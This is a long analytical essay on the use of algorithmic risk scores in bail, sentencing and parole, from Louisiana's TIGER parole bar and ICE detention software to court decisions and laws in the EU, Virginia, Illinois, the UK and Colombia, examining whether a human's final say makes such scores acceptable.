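
In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar moderate-risk white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents also responded more to the law, which widened the racial gap across the state. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. The two results may be compatible, since Albright studied the first bail decision rather than who stayed in jail, and part of the gap Albright found came from differences between counties.

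Kentucky later went further for minor cases. Since 2017, court staff across the state have been able to release some people charged with nonviolent misdemeanors without asking a judge, provided their scores are low enough. A judge's final say can't justify these releases, because no judge is involved. They are still among the easier automated decisions to defend, because anyone who doesn't qualify goes before a judge. A defendant whose score is too high by mistake spends some extra hours in jail but still gets a hearing. However, nobody checks for scores that are too low before people are released.

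### Louisiana's bar to a parole hearing

The final-say argument applies to parole boards only by analogy, because they are not courts. Louisiana's governor appoints the voting members of its Committee on Parole, and they decide whether a prisoner may leave early, not what the sentence should be. The analogy is close, though, because they too receive a risk score and have a duty to consider much else about the person.

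Under a law that Governor Jeff Landry signed in March 2024, the committee may grant parole only if every member at the hearing agrees and the prisoner meets five conditions. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024) lists them. A prisoner can meet four of them through effort: 36 months without a major disciplinary offense, 100 hours of pre-release programming if the prison offers it, any applicable substance abuse treatment, and a course or certificate in literacy, basic education or job skills. The fifth is a low-risk rating from a validated risk assessment tool.

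A companion law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed their crime on or after August 1, 2024, according to Monroe Free Press' *Bills that passed in the Special Criminal Justice Session*. The five conditions therefore matter mostly to people whose crimes were before that date.

The current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, forbids the committee to grant parole without a low-risk rating but does not expressly forbid a hearing. In practice, prisoners without that rating don't get a hearing either. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), staff may schedule one only after the prisoner has met the eligibility requirements, including the risk threshold. The statute also requires the committee to consider each prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison, but the committee can't grant parole on those grounds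 if the rating is moderate.

The statute does not name a tool or define "low." The head of the state's prison department approves the tool, and whoever sets the cutoff between low and moderate decides who may apply for parole. Moving that cutoff by one point could make many people eligible or ineligible for a hearing, without a vote in the legislature.

The low-risk clause is older than the bar. The Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010) contained the same words. Before 2024, prisoners who met the conditions could apparently win parole by a majority vote, while others needed a unanimous one. In 2024, legislators made the clause a requirement for everyone, which they could do without changing its wording or the tool's formula.

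### What TIGER was for

The tool is TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The prison department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of an effort to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, an attorney who helped create it, told ProPublica that the aim was to find the people most likely to reoffend and flood them with services such as addiction counseling and job training.

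A high rating was originally a reason to give a prisoner more help. It is now a reason to deny a hearing.

LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) reports that the TIGER score was already guiding decisions about who should get parole, and that law students used good scores to argue for their clients' release. In 2016, before the state adopted the tool, Nordyke helped a man imprisoned since he was 15 win parole, partly with a low score calculated for his hearing. ProPublica therefore goes too far in writing that nobody intended the tool for individual parole decisions. The developers wanted parole boards to see the score, but legislators made it a condition of parole.

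TIGER replaced a 13-question tool that was 62 percent accurate. LSU puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, based on 15 years of data on over 100,000 people released in Louisiana. That is an improvement, but an overall accuracy rate does not show how many people with a moderate rating would not reoffend. Experts gave ProPublica the example of a group in which 40 of every 100 people will reoffend. A parole board could at least try to tell the 40 from the other 60, but an eligibility bar excludes all 100.

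Most of what TIGER counts is in a prisoner's past: the crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. It does not count anything the person has done in prison to change. This makes some sense for a forecast if the developers found that old facts predict well, but two people with the same history get the same rating even if one spent ten years taking classes while the other kept getting into fights. Before 2024 the committee could consider that difference.

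Stevenson told ProPublica that counting past jobs "suggests that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier people." She also objected to counting drug convictions, because police arrest Black people for drug offenses more often than white people, although both groups use drugs at about the same rate. A board member who knew this could once discount a rating that was based on an old marijuana conviction, but nobody on the committee can do that now.

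The same would be true of an adjustment for sex. In 2021, a researcher working on TIGER told LSU that he and his colleagues were developing separate algorithms for men and women. If the department adopted them, a man and a woman with the same record could get different ratings, and one of them might lose the chance of a hearing. A judge who ordered cash bail after seeing a sex-based score could say that other facts supported the order. Louisiana could not make that defense, because the rating alone would have excluded the prisoner.

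### Alonzo Allen and Calvin Alexander

Alonzo Allen got a 40-year sentence in 2012 for drug crimes and carrying a gun. The state had already revoked his parole twice, and prison staff had written him up for contraband, including a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

At his parole hearing in 2021, the warden praised his work on his addictions and noted that he kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A committee member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said he thought it was. The committee voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck and had not violated his parole.

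Calvin Alexander had the same rating and a similar record. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug crimes. In prison he had trained for a trade, started drug treatment and taken anger management classes, and his disciplinary record was clean. But he had violated parole on a 1994 drug possession conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew, and that counted heavily against him.

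Two months before his hearing was due in September 2024, prison officials wrote to him that he was no longer eligible. He told ProPublica that, from what officials had said, he could do nothing to change his score, and he compared this to "walking into a brick wall." He also said that prisoners had no idea how the scores worked.

Allen's success does not prove that his rating was wrong, since many people at moderate risk never reoffend. The committee also might not have released Alexander. But Allen, unlike Alexander, could put Roche's question to the test.

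All four claims in the final-say argument fail for Alexander. The rating was the deciding factor, not just information. The committee members had no power to disregard it, so it made no difference whether they understood its limits. They never considered his case, so they gave no independent reasons. If an official had recorded a parole revocation that never happened, Alexander would have had no hearing at which to raise the error and would have had to persuade the prison department to correct it.

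The committee can use its remaining discretion only to refuse release. It can still keep a low-risk prisoner in prison, but it can't release one at moderate risk.

Some members did not use that discretion well when they had it, and refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the committee until 2024, paid more attention to a prisoner's record in custody and to what the warden and the victims wanted. Another former member, Keith Jones, asked of the new rule, "Why have a parole board?" He, Marabella and a third former member did not object to TIGER as one factor among many.

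### How much of the fall in paroles is due to the score?

About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings in 2025, though some of them would have been ineligible for parole anyway. Between August 1 and December 13, 2024, the committee canceled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's score. That count excludes people who would have applied later but can no longer do so.

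The committee paroled 858 people in the two years before Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, ProPublica reported in January 2026. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. Before Landry took office, the committee granted parole in about 48 percent of hearings. At that rate, 714 hearings would have led to 343 paroles. By this rough measure, about three quarters of the drop in paroles came from holding fewer hearings and the rest from denying parole more often.

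The risk rating is only one reason for the drop in hearings. Prisoners now need a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The board also attributes the decline to a rise in the share of prisoners convicted of violent crimes, from about 43 percent in 2012 to more than 55 percent in 2025. A 2017 law had also temporarily increased the number of people eligible. But Landry's first two years include seven months before the rating became a requirement, so the figures may understate its effect.

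More surprisingly, the committee's approval rate fell by almost half. A rating that simply removed the riskiest applicants should have left the committee with stronger candidates and a higher approval rate. The unanimous vote requirement probably explains some of the drop. If each of three members independently supports 60 percent of applicants, a majority will support about 65 percent, but all three will support only about 22 percent. Landry also appointed five of the seven members. Two of his appointees voted for parole in only about 21 percent of their cases, while the chair, whom his predecessor had appointed, did so almost twice as often.

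Paroles rose from 71 in 2024 to 114 in 2025, but that is still fewer than ten a month, compared with about 36 a month in the two years before Landry took office.

Abolishing the bar would give Alexander a hearing, but the people who heard his case could still keep him in prison. In July 2025, Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for armed robbery, apologized to his victim and had an offer of housing and a job. He stayed in prison because one member of the three-person panel, Steve Prator, voted no. Prator had been a police chief, and his detectives had investigated the robbery.

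### The efficiency defense

The bill's author, State Senator Patrick McMath, said hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved early release. ProPublica replied that the number of cases the board heard fell by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. Both claims could be true, because a backlog of applications can grow while a board holds fewer hearings.

The bigger problem with McMath's defense is that his own law requires the committee to schedule hearings in the order prisoners apply, as far as feasible. So a strong candidate must still wait behind a weaker one who applied first. If the aim was to reach the best candidates quickly, the state could have used the scores to hear low-risk prisoners first and everyone else afterward.

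The savings are also small next to the cost of keeping people in prison. Holding someone in a Louisiana state prison costs about $37,000 a year, while supervising someone on parole costs about $2,200. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a prediction by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organization, that the state's rollback of parole as a whole will double its prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. Most of that probably comes from abolishing parole for new crimes, not from the risk rating.

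Public safety is a more serious argument for the bar, but the committee's record doesn't support it well. About 23 percent of the people it paroled returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. The difference is partly because the committee chose safer people, so it doesn't prove that parole prevents crime. But the committee paroled them before the bar existed, when it could still release people like Allen, so its members seem to have chosen fairly well without the bar.

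Some of the excluded prisoners will leave before their sentences end, because Louisiana law requires their release once they have earned enough credit for good conduct. In its 2025 fiscal year, the board began reviewing these prisoners' risk information to decide whether they needed special conditions of supervision. The board may therefore examine a prisoner's case closely to set a curfew, even though his exclusion kept it from considering him for earlier release.

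### The retroactivity objection

The U.S. Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, the critic of demographic risk scores, told ProPublica that Louisiana's rule appears to do this, because people have traditionally regarded the chance of parole as part of a sentence and prisoners can't lower their scores through good behavior.

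The state could reply that parole was never guaranteed, and that the committee turned down about half the people it heard even before 2024. In *Garner v. Jones* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Georgia rule that let the parole board wait eight years instead of three before reconsidering some prisoners. The Court held that a prisoner must show that a rule change creates a significant risk of longer imprisonment. It declined to strike down the Georgia rule on its face, partly because the board could still hold an earlier review if a prisoner's circumstances changed.

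That reasoning is close to the final-say argument, since officials' discretion was part of the reason for upholding a harsh rule. Louisiana can't use it, because its committee can't make an exception for a moderate-risk prisoner, however much he has changed. Starr's objection therefore looks strong, although a prisoner would still have to show that he had a realistic chance of parole under the old rules.

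Prisoners have few other ways to challenge the rule. Louisiana law gives them no right to appeal the committee's decisions about release, as Cole (2025) explained for the state's supreme court in *Gerald Williams vs. Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections*. Alexander had only a letter and no decision to appeal.

The low-risk rule remained in place after the 2026 legislative session. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026), about a law that took effect that August, treats the low-risk requirement as existing law for people who committed their crimes as juveniles. Parole Project's *Advancing Reentry* (2026), a review of the session by a group that helps released prisoners, describes several modest reforms but no broad change. Even the Louisiana Legislature's *HB 491* (2026), a bill to let more people with life sentences seek parole, included the same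 requirement.

ProPublica reports that Louisiana exempted undocumented immigrants from its new parole restrictions so that the federal government could deport them. Legislators evidently thought that releasing someone without a low-risk rating was sometimes acceptable.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help officers, who are not judges, decide whether to detain people while their deportation cases continue. The software rates each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then makes a recommendation that a supervisor can overrule.

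In 2018, Reuters reported that ICE had changed the software in 2017 so that it could recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor, but could no longer recommend release. Officers still had formal authority to release people.

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, civil rights lawyers sued over detention in the New York area. According to data in the case, ICE's New York office released about 47 percent of the people it rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, but only about 3 percent from then until September 2019. ICE denied that it had a policy of refusing release. In March 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed and ordered the office to consider each case individually before denying release.

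The altered recommendation gave no information about a person's risk, because it could not distinguish the people ICE should release from everyone else. It still mattered, because officers who detained someone were following official advice but had no recommendation to point to if they wanted to release someone.

The figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the software, since officers may also have been responding to orders or to the politics of the time. But the case shows that officials can leave the final say to a person while changing the advice until it is almost always the same. A defendant who could inspect only the formula for the risk ratings would miss this, because ICE changed how it used the ratings.

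### Proposed sentences in Malaysia and China

A judge who is given a risk score still has to work out the sentence. In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing software that proposed the sentence itself in cases of drug possession and rape. A company owned by the Sarawak government built the software from records of sentences between 2014 and 2019. The judge could accept, raise or lower the proposed sentence.

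The defense lawyer Hamid Ismail objected when a court used the software to help sentence his client for possessing a small amount of drugs. He argued that Malaysia's criminal procedure code did not provide for AI in sentencing and that using it was unconstitutional. He also thought the proposed sentence was too harsh. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, which covered the case in 2022, reported that the developer had removed race from the model. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, thought five years of cases was a limited basis for the software.

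According to the same report, judges followed the proposal in about a third of cases. Some gave shorter sentences because of mitigating facts, and others gave longer ones because they thought the proposal would not deter people. These judges did not automatically accept the software's proposals, but the figure does not show how much the proposals influenced the sentences they chose instead.

Independent reasons for a sentence are harder to identify when the software proposes the sentence itself. A judge who receives a risk score can say that the seriousness of the crime supports the sentence regardless of the score. But the output of a model trained on past sentences already reflects seriousness, as far as its data record it. The model also predicts what judges have done rather than what they should do, so if judges used to punish poor defendants too harshly, an accurate model will propose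 sentences that are too harsh for them.

Some Chinese courts have used software that checks the judge's work. Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues describe such systems in *Automating Fairness?* (2021). The software compares a judge's draft decision with the results of similar past cases and issues a warning if the sentence is too far from them. Some systems can also alert the judge's superiors.

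A warning that a sentence is far from the average has an advantage over a number given at the start, because the judge reaches a decision before seeing the comparison. It can catch a typing error or a sentence that no other judge would have given. But if a superior also sees the warning, the judge has a career reason to stay close to the average. Departing from the average is still legal, and China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may only assist judges. Even so, judges who expect to have to explain every unusual sentence may stop giving such sentences, including to the unusual defendants who deserve them.

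The choice of "similar" cases therefore matters about as much as the choice of a norming group. Suppose the software matches thefts by the value of the goods but not by whether the thief was hungry. A judge who is lenient to a hungry thief will look inconsistent. The warning will correctly report that the judge departed from the matched cases, but the comparison will be misleading because it ignores the thief's hunger.

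### Language models

Judges can also get advice from a general-purpose language model that no court has chosen or tested for the task. In March 2023, Judge Anoop Chitkara of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court was deciding whether to grant bail to a man accused of taking part in a fatal assault. He asked ChatGPT about the law on bail when attackers have acted with cruelty. He refused bail and quoted the answer in his order, adding that the reference to ChatGPT was not an opinion on the merits of the case and was meant only to give a broader picture.

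This resembles Judge Horne's assurance that the COMPAS score had only confirmed what he already thought. Chitkara asked about the law, not about the man's chance of reoffending, so the answer was easier to check. Any lawyer could look up the bail cases and point out a mistake.

A language model's estimate of a defendant's risk would be much harder to check than a PSA or COMPAS score. The PSA has nine factors and a published table of points, and even COMPAS has a fixed formula that researchers can test against later arrests. A language model has no fixed list of factors, and its answer can change with the wording of the question or when the company updates the model. If a judge mentions that the defendant is a man, nobody can tell how much that changed the estimate. The estimate might be sensible, but the judge would have no rearrest rate for people who had received the same one.

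The defendant may also never learn that the judge consulted a chatbot. Loomis knew that the judge had a COMPAS chart because it was attached to the presentence report. The man in Chitkara's court knew that the judge had used ChatGPT because Chitkara wrote about it in the order. If a judge consults a chatbot privately and cites only the defendant's record, the defense has no score, question or answer to contest.

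## Laws that depend on whether a human or a machine decided

Several legislatures have written the final-say argument into law, allowing software to advise on bail, sentences or parole but requiring a human to decide. Courts can apply a formal or a substantive test to such a rule. A decision passes the formal test if a person with the authority to make it made or signed it. It fails the substantive test if the score in effect determined the decision, whoever signed. If an official signs a letter telling a Louisiana prisoner that his risk rating bars him from parole, the decision might pass a lenient formal test but would fail any serious substantive one.

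Many laws forbid decisions based "solely" on a score. A judge can nearly always cite something besides the score, so if courts read "solely" literally, adding one sentence about the defendant's record is enough to make a forbidden decision permissible. European courts have gone furthest in deciding how literally to read the word, though mostly in cases about credit.

### Which European rule covers criminal courts

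Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorizes with suitable safeguards.

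The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors or criminal courts handle data to prosecute crimes or carry out sentences. Its preamble extends it to courts, although data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial role.

Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may still authorize such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. A country could therefore let software make the initial decision and offer human intervention only afterward.

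The directive also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as race, religion and health. Sex is not on that list. A man who objected to extra points for being male would have to rely on general equality law, such as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Neither law defines how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. In 2017 guidelines on the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. That rules out a clerk who only passes on the result, but a judge always has that authority.

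### SCHUFA and the bank's final say

A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a company that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. The company gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

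This was the final-say argument applied to a bank instead of a judge. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected it in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), based on the facts sent by a court in Wiesbaden.

Article 22 applied only if there was a decision that was based solely on automated processing and significantly affected the woman. The Court of Justice held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and it affected her significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Since the score played "a determining role", producing it already counted as the decision, even though a bank employee later signed the refusal.

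The Court also considered what would happen if, as SCHUFA argued, only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would be unable to get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank did not have the information to do so. A defendant whose judge relies on a secret formula is in much the same position.

Under the ruling, a credit score that plays a determining role in a decision is unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. A national law that authorizes such scores must require sound statistical methods, steps to correct errors and prevent discrimination, and a way for people to get human intervention and contest the result. The Court left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law met these requirements.

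These duties apply to the company before any customer is turned down. They resemble Ben Green's proposal that institutions check a tool rather than rely on the person who uses it. They may also have influenced SCHUFA, which has since moved to a points system from 0 to 999. According to PwC Legal, consumers can now see how much each criterion counts and recalculate their own scores. SCHUFA once called these weights a trade secret, but evidently it can stay in business without hiding them from the people it scores.

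### What an explanation must contain

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained itself properly, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. Another court then appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed to see her data, the formula, the value the company had given each of her factors, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer.

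In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which data it used. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not.

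That last suggestion would help a defendant more than many kinds of disclosure. Take the man whose file wrongly recorded a return to custody while on parole. If staff had to tell him that he would be medium risk without that entry, his lawyer would know at once that the error mattered. The company could disclose this without revealing every weight in the formula. Because this would not show whether the formula was sound, researchers would still need more information than he does.

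The Court ruled that a company that wants to withhold a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule when it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. Wexler's proposal for American criminal cases would similarly use protective orders instead of a blanket privilege.

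CK had been waiting more than five years since the first ruling in her favor. A bail decision takes a few minutes.

The GDPR guarantees an explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If a human plays a real part in the decision, the person it affects may lose the right to learn how the score was computed, even though the score still influenced the result. An agency could then use the judge's final say as a reason not to explain the score.

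### Why credit cases may not apply to judges

Lawyers for a European defendant would want to argue that a risk score is the real bail decision, just as SCHUFA's score was the real loan decision, but they would face several difficulties.

First, the rulings interpret the GDPR, while the Law Enforcement Directive covers criminal courts. Article 11 of the directive uses nearly the same words as Article 22 of the GDPR, so the reasoning in *SCHUFA* could carry over. The reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* would be harder to apply because it depends on a clause entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the directive's article on access to data lacks. A defendant would have to find a similar right in national criminal procedure or in the right to a fair trial.

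*SCHUFA* also depended on evidence about how banks behave. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding. Judges might behave differently. In Dane County, judges who saw a PSA recommendation of cash bail followed it in only about half of cases, far from "almost all". The PSA influenced those judges, but it did not have a determining role in the sense the Court described.

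A high rate of agreement between judges and risk scores would not prove that the scores decided the cases, since judges often reach the same view without a score. This is less of a problem with banks, because a lender that receives a low score often has little else to go on, while a judge also has the case file, the lawyers on both sides and the defendant to consider.

The calculation may not be wholly automatic. Loan companies usually take their data from databases, but the parole evaluator who answered question 19 about Glenn Rodríguez had to form an opinion. A state could argue that a score based partly on such answers doesn't rest "solely" on automated processing. This would be a poor reason to deny protection, because the evaluator's opinion was what Rodríguez most needed to challenge.

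An older case, *Commission v. Spain*, may be a better guide. Biltgen (2024), a speech by a judge of the Court of Justice, discusses it first in a survey of rulings on automated decisions. Spanish officials had refused entry or visas to two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens because Germany had listed them in a shared border database. In 2006 the Court held that Spain should first have checked whether each man posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. People had made the listings, so the ruling was not about algorithms. But the officials, like judges, had a duty to assess the individual, and the Court did not accept that they had met it by acting on Germany's warning.

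### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

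The exception contains a version of the final-say argument, but it usefully requires the human to have independent evidence first. It fits a detective investigating a suspect better than a judge deciding on bail, because it covers assessments of whether someone was involved in a crime, while a risk score predicts future crime.

A court could still find that most risk scores fall outside the ban. Legislators listed some tools for predicting reoffending as "high-risk", a category that is legal but regulated, so they evidently expected some to be lawful. But EU law defines profiling broadly, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's behavior, and a score calculated from age and past convictions is arguably just profiling. Defenders would reply that such a score isn't used "solely" on the basis of profiling, because convictions are verifiable facts and the judge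 adds an assessment.

The high-risk list in the Act's Annex III also includes AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. A score that a probation service calculates and a judge reads might fit under either entry. Very simple tools may fall outside both entries, because the Act covers only "AI systems" and the European Commission's guidelines exclude some basic prediction methods from that term. That would do little harm if a tool's points table were published, but more if its owner kept the points secret.

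Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This requires much more than a signature. It covers most of what a judge needs to correct a score, except time and knowledge of the defendant. But it concerns only what overseers are able to do, so a court could comply even if its judges had excellent training and never departed from the score.

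Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly closes the gap in the GDPR. It gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if the decision did not rest solely on the system's output.

The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it days before. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III will now apply from December 2, 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, on the political deal reached in May, lists law enforcement among the affected uses. Until December 2027, a European defendant can invoke the ban on prediction based solely on profiling, but not the oversight duty in Article 14.

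### How Virginia changed its test

Virginia considered a fairly demanding rule in 2025 but ended up with a formal one. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, told WVTF that it aimed to prevent "over-reliance on artificial intelligence tools", which he said often had biases and lacked transparency (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025).

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), as Hayes introduced it, would have required a qualified person to review and approve any AI recommendation before using it in a decision on pretrial release, sentencing, probation or parole. That person would also have had to record the recommendation and why they accepted, modified or rejected it.

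Two weeks later, a committee of the Virginia General Assembly replaced this with a ban on using a tool's output as "the sole basis" for a decision, and left sentencing off the list of covered decisions. The bill that both chambers then passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), put sentencing back and kept the ban in slightly different words.

Governor Glenn Youngkin returned the bill with a recommendation that weakened it, though The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) describes the recommendation as requiring human oversight. The final law bars covered decisions made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker", but it no longer bans deciding solely on the basis of a prediction. Both chambers agreed with no votes against, and the law took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Plural Policy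 (2025).

The difference matters if a judge signs a stack of recommendations without reading the files. Under the earlier text, a defendant could have argued that the prediction was the sole basis for the order, but now the state can answer that a human was involved. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), which still had the weaker wording in June 2026, does not define involvement. A court could read a stricter requirement into its statement that the judicial officer "shall" make the decision, but the text does not expressly require the officer to understand the tool, consider anything else or give reasons.

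The statute allows "any challenge or objection permitted by law" to the use of a prediction, which preserves existing objections without creating new ones. The statute would not have helped Christopher Brooks, whose risk score raised his sentencing range in Virginia two decades earlier, because a human judge chose his 18-month sentence.

Dropping the duty to keep records was probably the larger loss. The records would have shown how often Virginia's judges depart from each tool and what reasons they give, though judges could have satisfied the duty with stock phrases, as many in Kentucky seem to have done. *Authorized Use of Artificial Intelligence in Virginia's Judicial System*, the court system's own policy, repeats the formal test and does not authorize systems that decide without a human decision-maker.

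### Illinois and the score as sole basis

Illinois law, *725 ILCS 5/110-6.1*, bars courts from using risk assessment tools "as the sole basis to deny pretrial release". It also requires individualized decisions and says no single factor may be the only reason for detention.

The ban adds less than it seems to, because other parts of the same law already make it nearly impossible to detain someone on a score alone. The law presumes that every defendant will be released. To overcome that presumption, the prosecution must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant probably committed a listed offense, that he poses a real threat or is likely to flee, and that no conditions of release would be enough. A judge who orders detention must explain in writing why less restrictive conditions would not work, and the defendant can appeal.

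A companion section, the Illinois General Assembly's *Determining the amount of bail and conditions of release*, does more to limit secrecy than any ban on relying solely on a score. Any risk tool a court uses to set conditions must be regularly validated. The defendant's lawyer must receive the information and scoring system behind the result and may challenge the tool's validity, rights that Loomis did not have in Wisconsin.

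Illinois law is weaker on gender. The Illinois General Assembly's *Statewide risk-assessment tool* requires the state's supreme court only to consider establishing a tool that does not discriminate by race or gender.

In Chicago, the main complaint is that judges ignore the score. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed volunteers' observations of detention hearings in May and June 2025. About 30 percent of the defendants had low PSA scores that pointed to release with limited conditions. Judges ordered jail or electronic monitoring for 80 percent of that group.

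The study comes from a network that campaigned for the law, and it covers only cases in which prosecutors had asked for detention. A defendant with a low score may face a serious charge, and the statute directs judges to consider the circumstances of the offense. Segal and colleagues write that judges are supposed to take the score into account, but the statute's section on risk tools only allows them to do so. Many of these decisions could therefore have been lawful, and some may have been right.

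Even so, the figures show that the protection is one-sided. Illinois limits how much a high score can count against a defendant, but no rule requires a judge to explain why a low score did not count in the defendant's favor. Judges are clearly making the decisions in these cases, and defendants with low scores have still been jailed.

### Britain and Colombia

The UK has moved closer to a substantive test of human involvement. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the UK has replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also added a parallel test for law enforcement.

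This is better than asking whether a human was present, but "meaningful" still needs a definition, which ministers can set by regulation. They could require that the reviewer have time and relevant information, or declare that a routine signature is enough. The Act also loosened the general restriction on automated decisions, so British law now has a stricter standard for human involvement but allows more decisions without it.

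In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was hearing an appeal about whether a health insurer had to cover costs for an autistic child. He asked ChatGPT about the law and printed its answers in his ruling in the child's favor. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot. The court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, that judges must disclose their use of it and check its answers, and that the judiciary's governing council should issue guidance.

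Checking whether the judge decided before opening the software is more useful than checking for a signature. A court can verify this, at least if the judge dated a draft beforehand, which Wisconsin's rules did not require Judge Horne to do. The Colombian approach is harder to apply to a tool meant to change decisions. If a judge writes down "release", sees a high score and orders detention instead, the draft shows that the score mattered but not whether the judge was right to follow it.

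### One judge and 500 recommendations

Suppose a bail judge hears 500 cases in a year and follows the software's recommendation in every one, detaining 200 people and releasing 300. A private company owns the software and keeps its weights secret. One of the people detained is a 23-year-old charged with burglary who has missed two court dates. The judge hears the lawyers for three minutes, says that the missed dates and the assessment justify detention, and signs the order.

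| Rule | What it requires | The burglary case |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's statute | Involvement of a human decision-maker | Satisfied, because the judge heard the case and signed |
| Illinois's sole-basis ban | Some basis for detention besides the score | Satisfied, because the judge also cited the missed dates |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | A judge able to understand and override the score | Unclear without knowing what training and information the judge had |
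| The UK's test | Meaningful human involvement | Doubtful, given the short hearing and the judge's record |
| The reasoning in *SCHUFA* | Safeguards if the score has a determining role | Probably triggered, because every recommendation became an order |

The man might still go free in Illinois, but for other reasons. His lawyer would be entitled to the scoring system, and the prosecution would need much more than two missed court dates. As Segal and colleagues explain, isolated missed hearings do not prove that someone is trying to escape prosecution.

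A judge who would have made nearly all the same decisions without the software would have the same perfect record, so the record alone doesn't show that this judge fails a substantive test. Withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County trial did, would show how much this judge relies on it.

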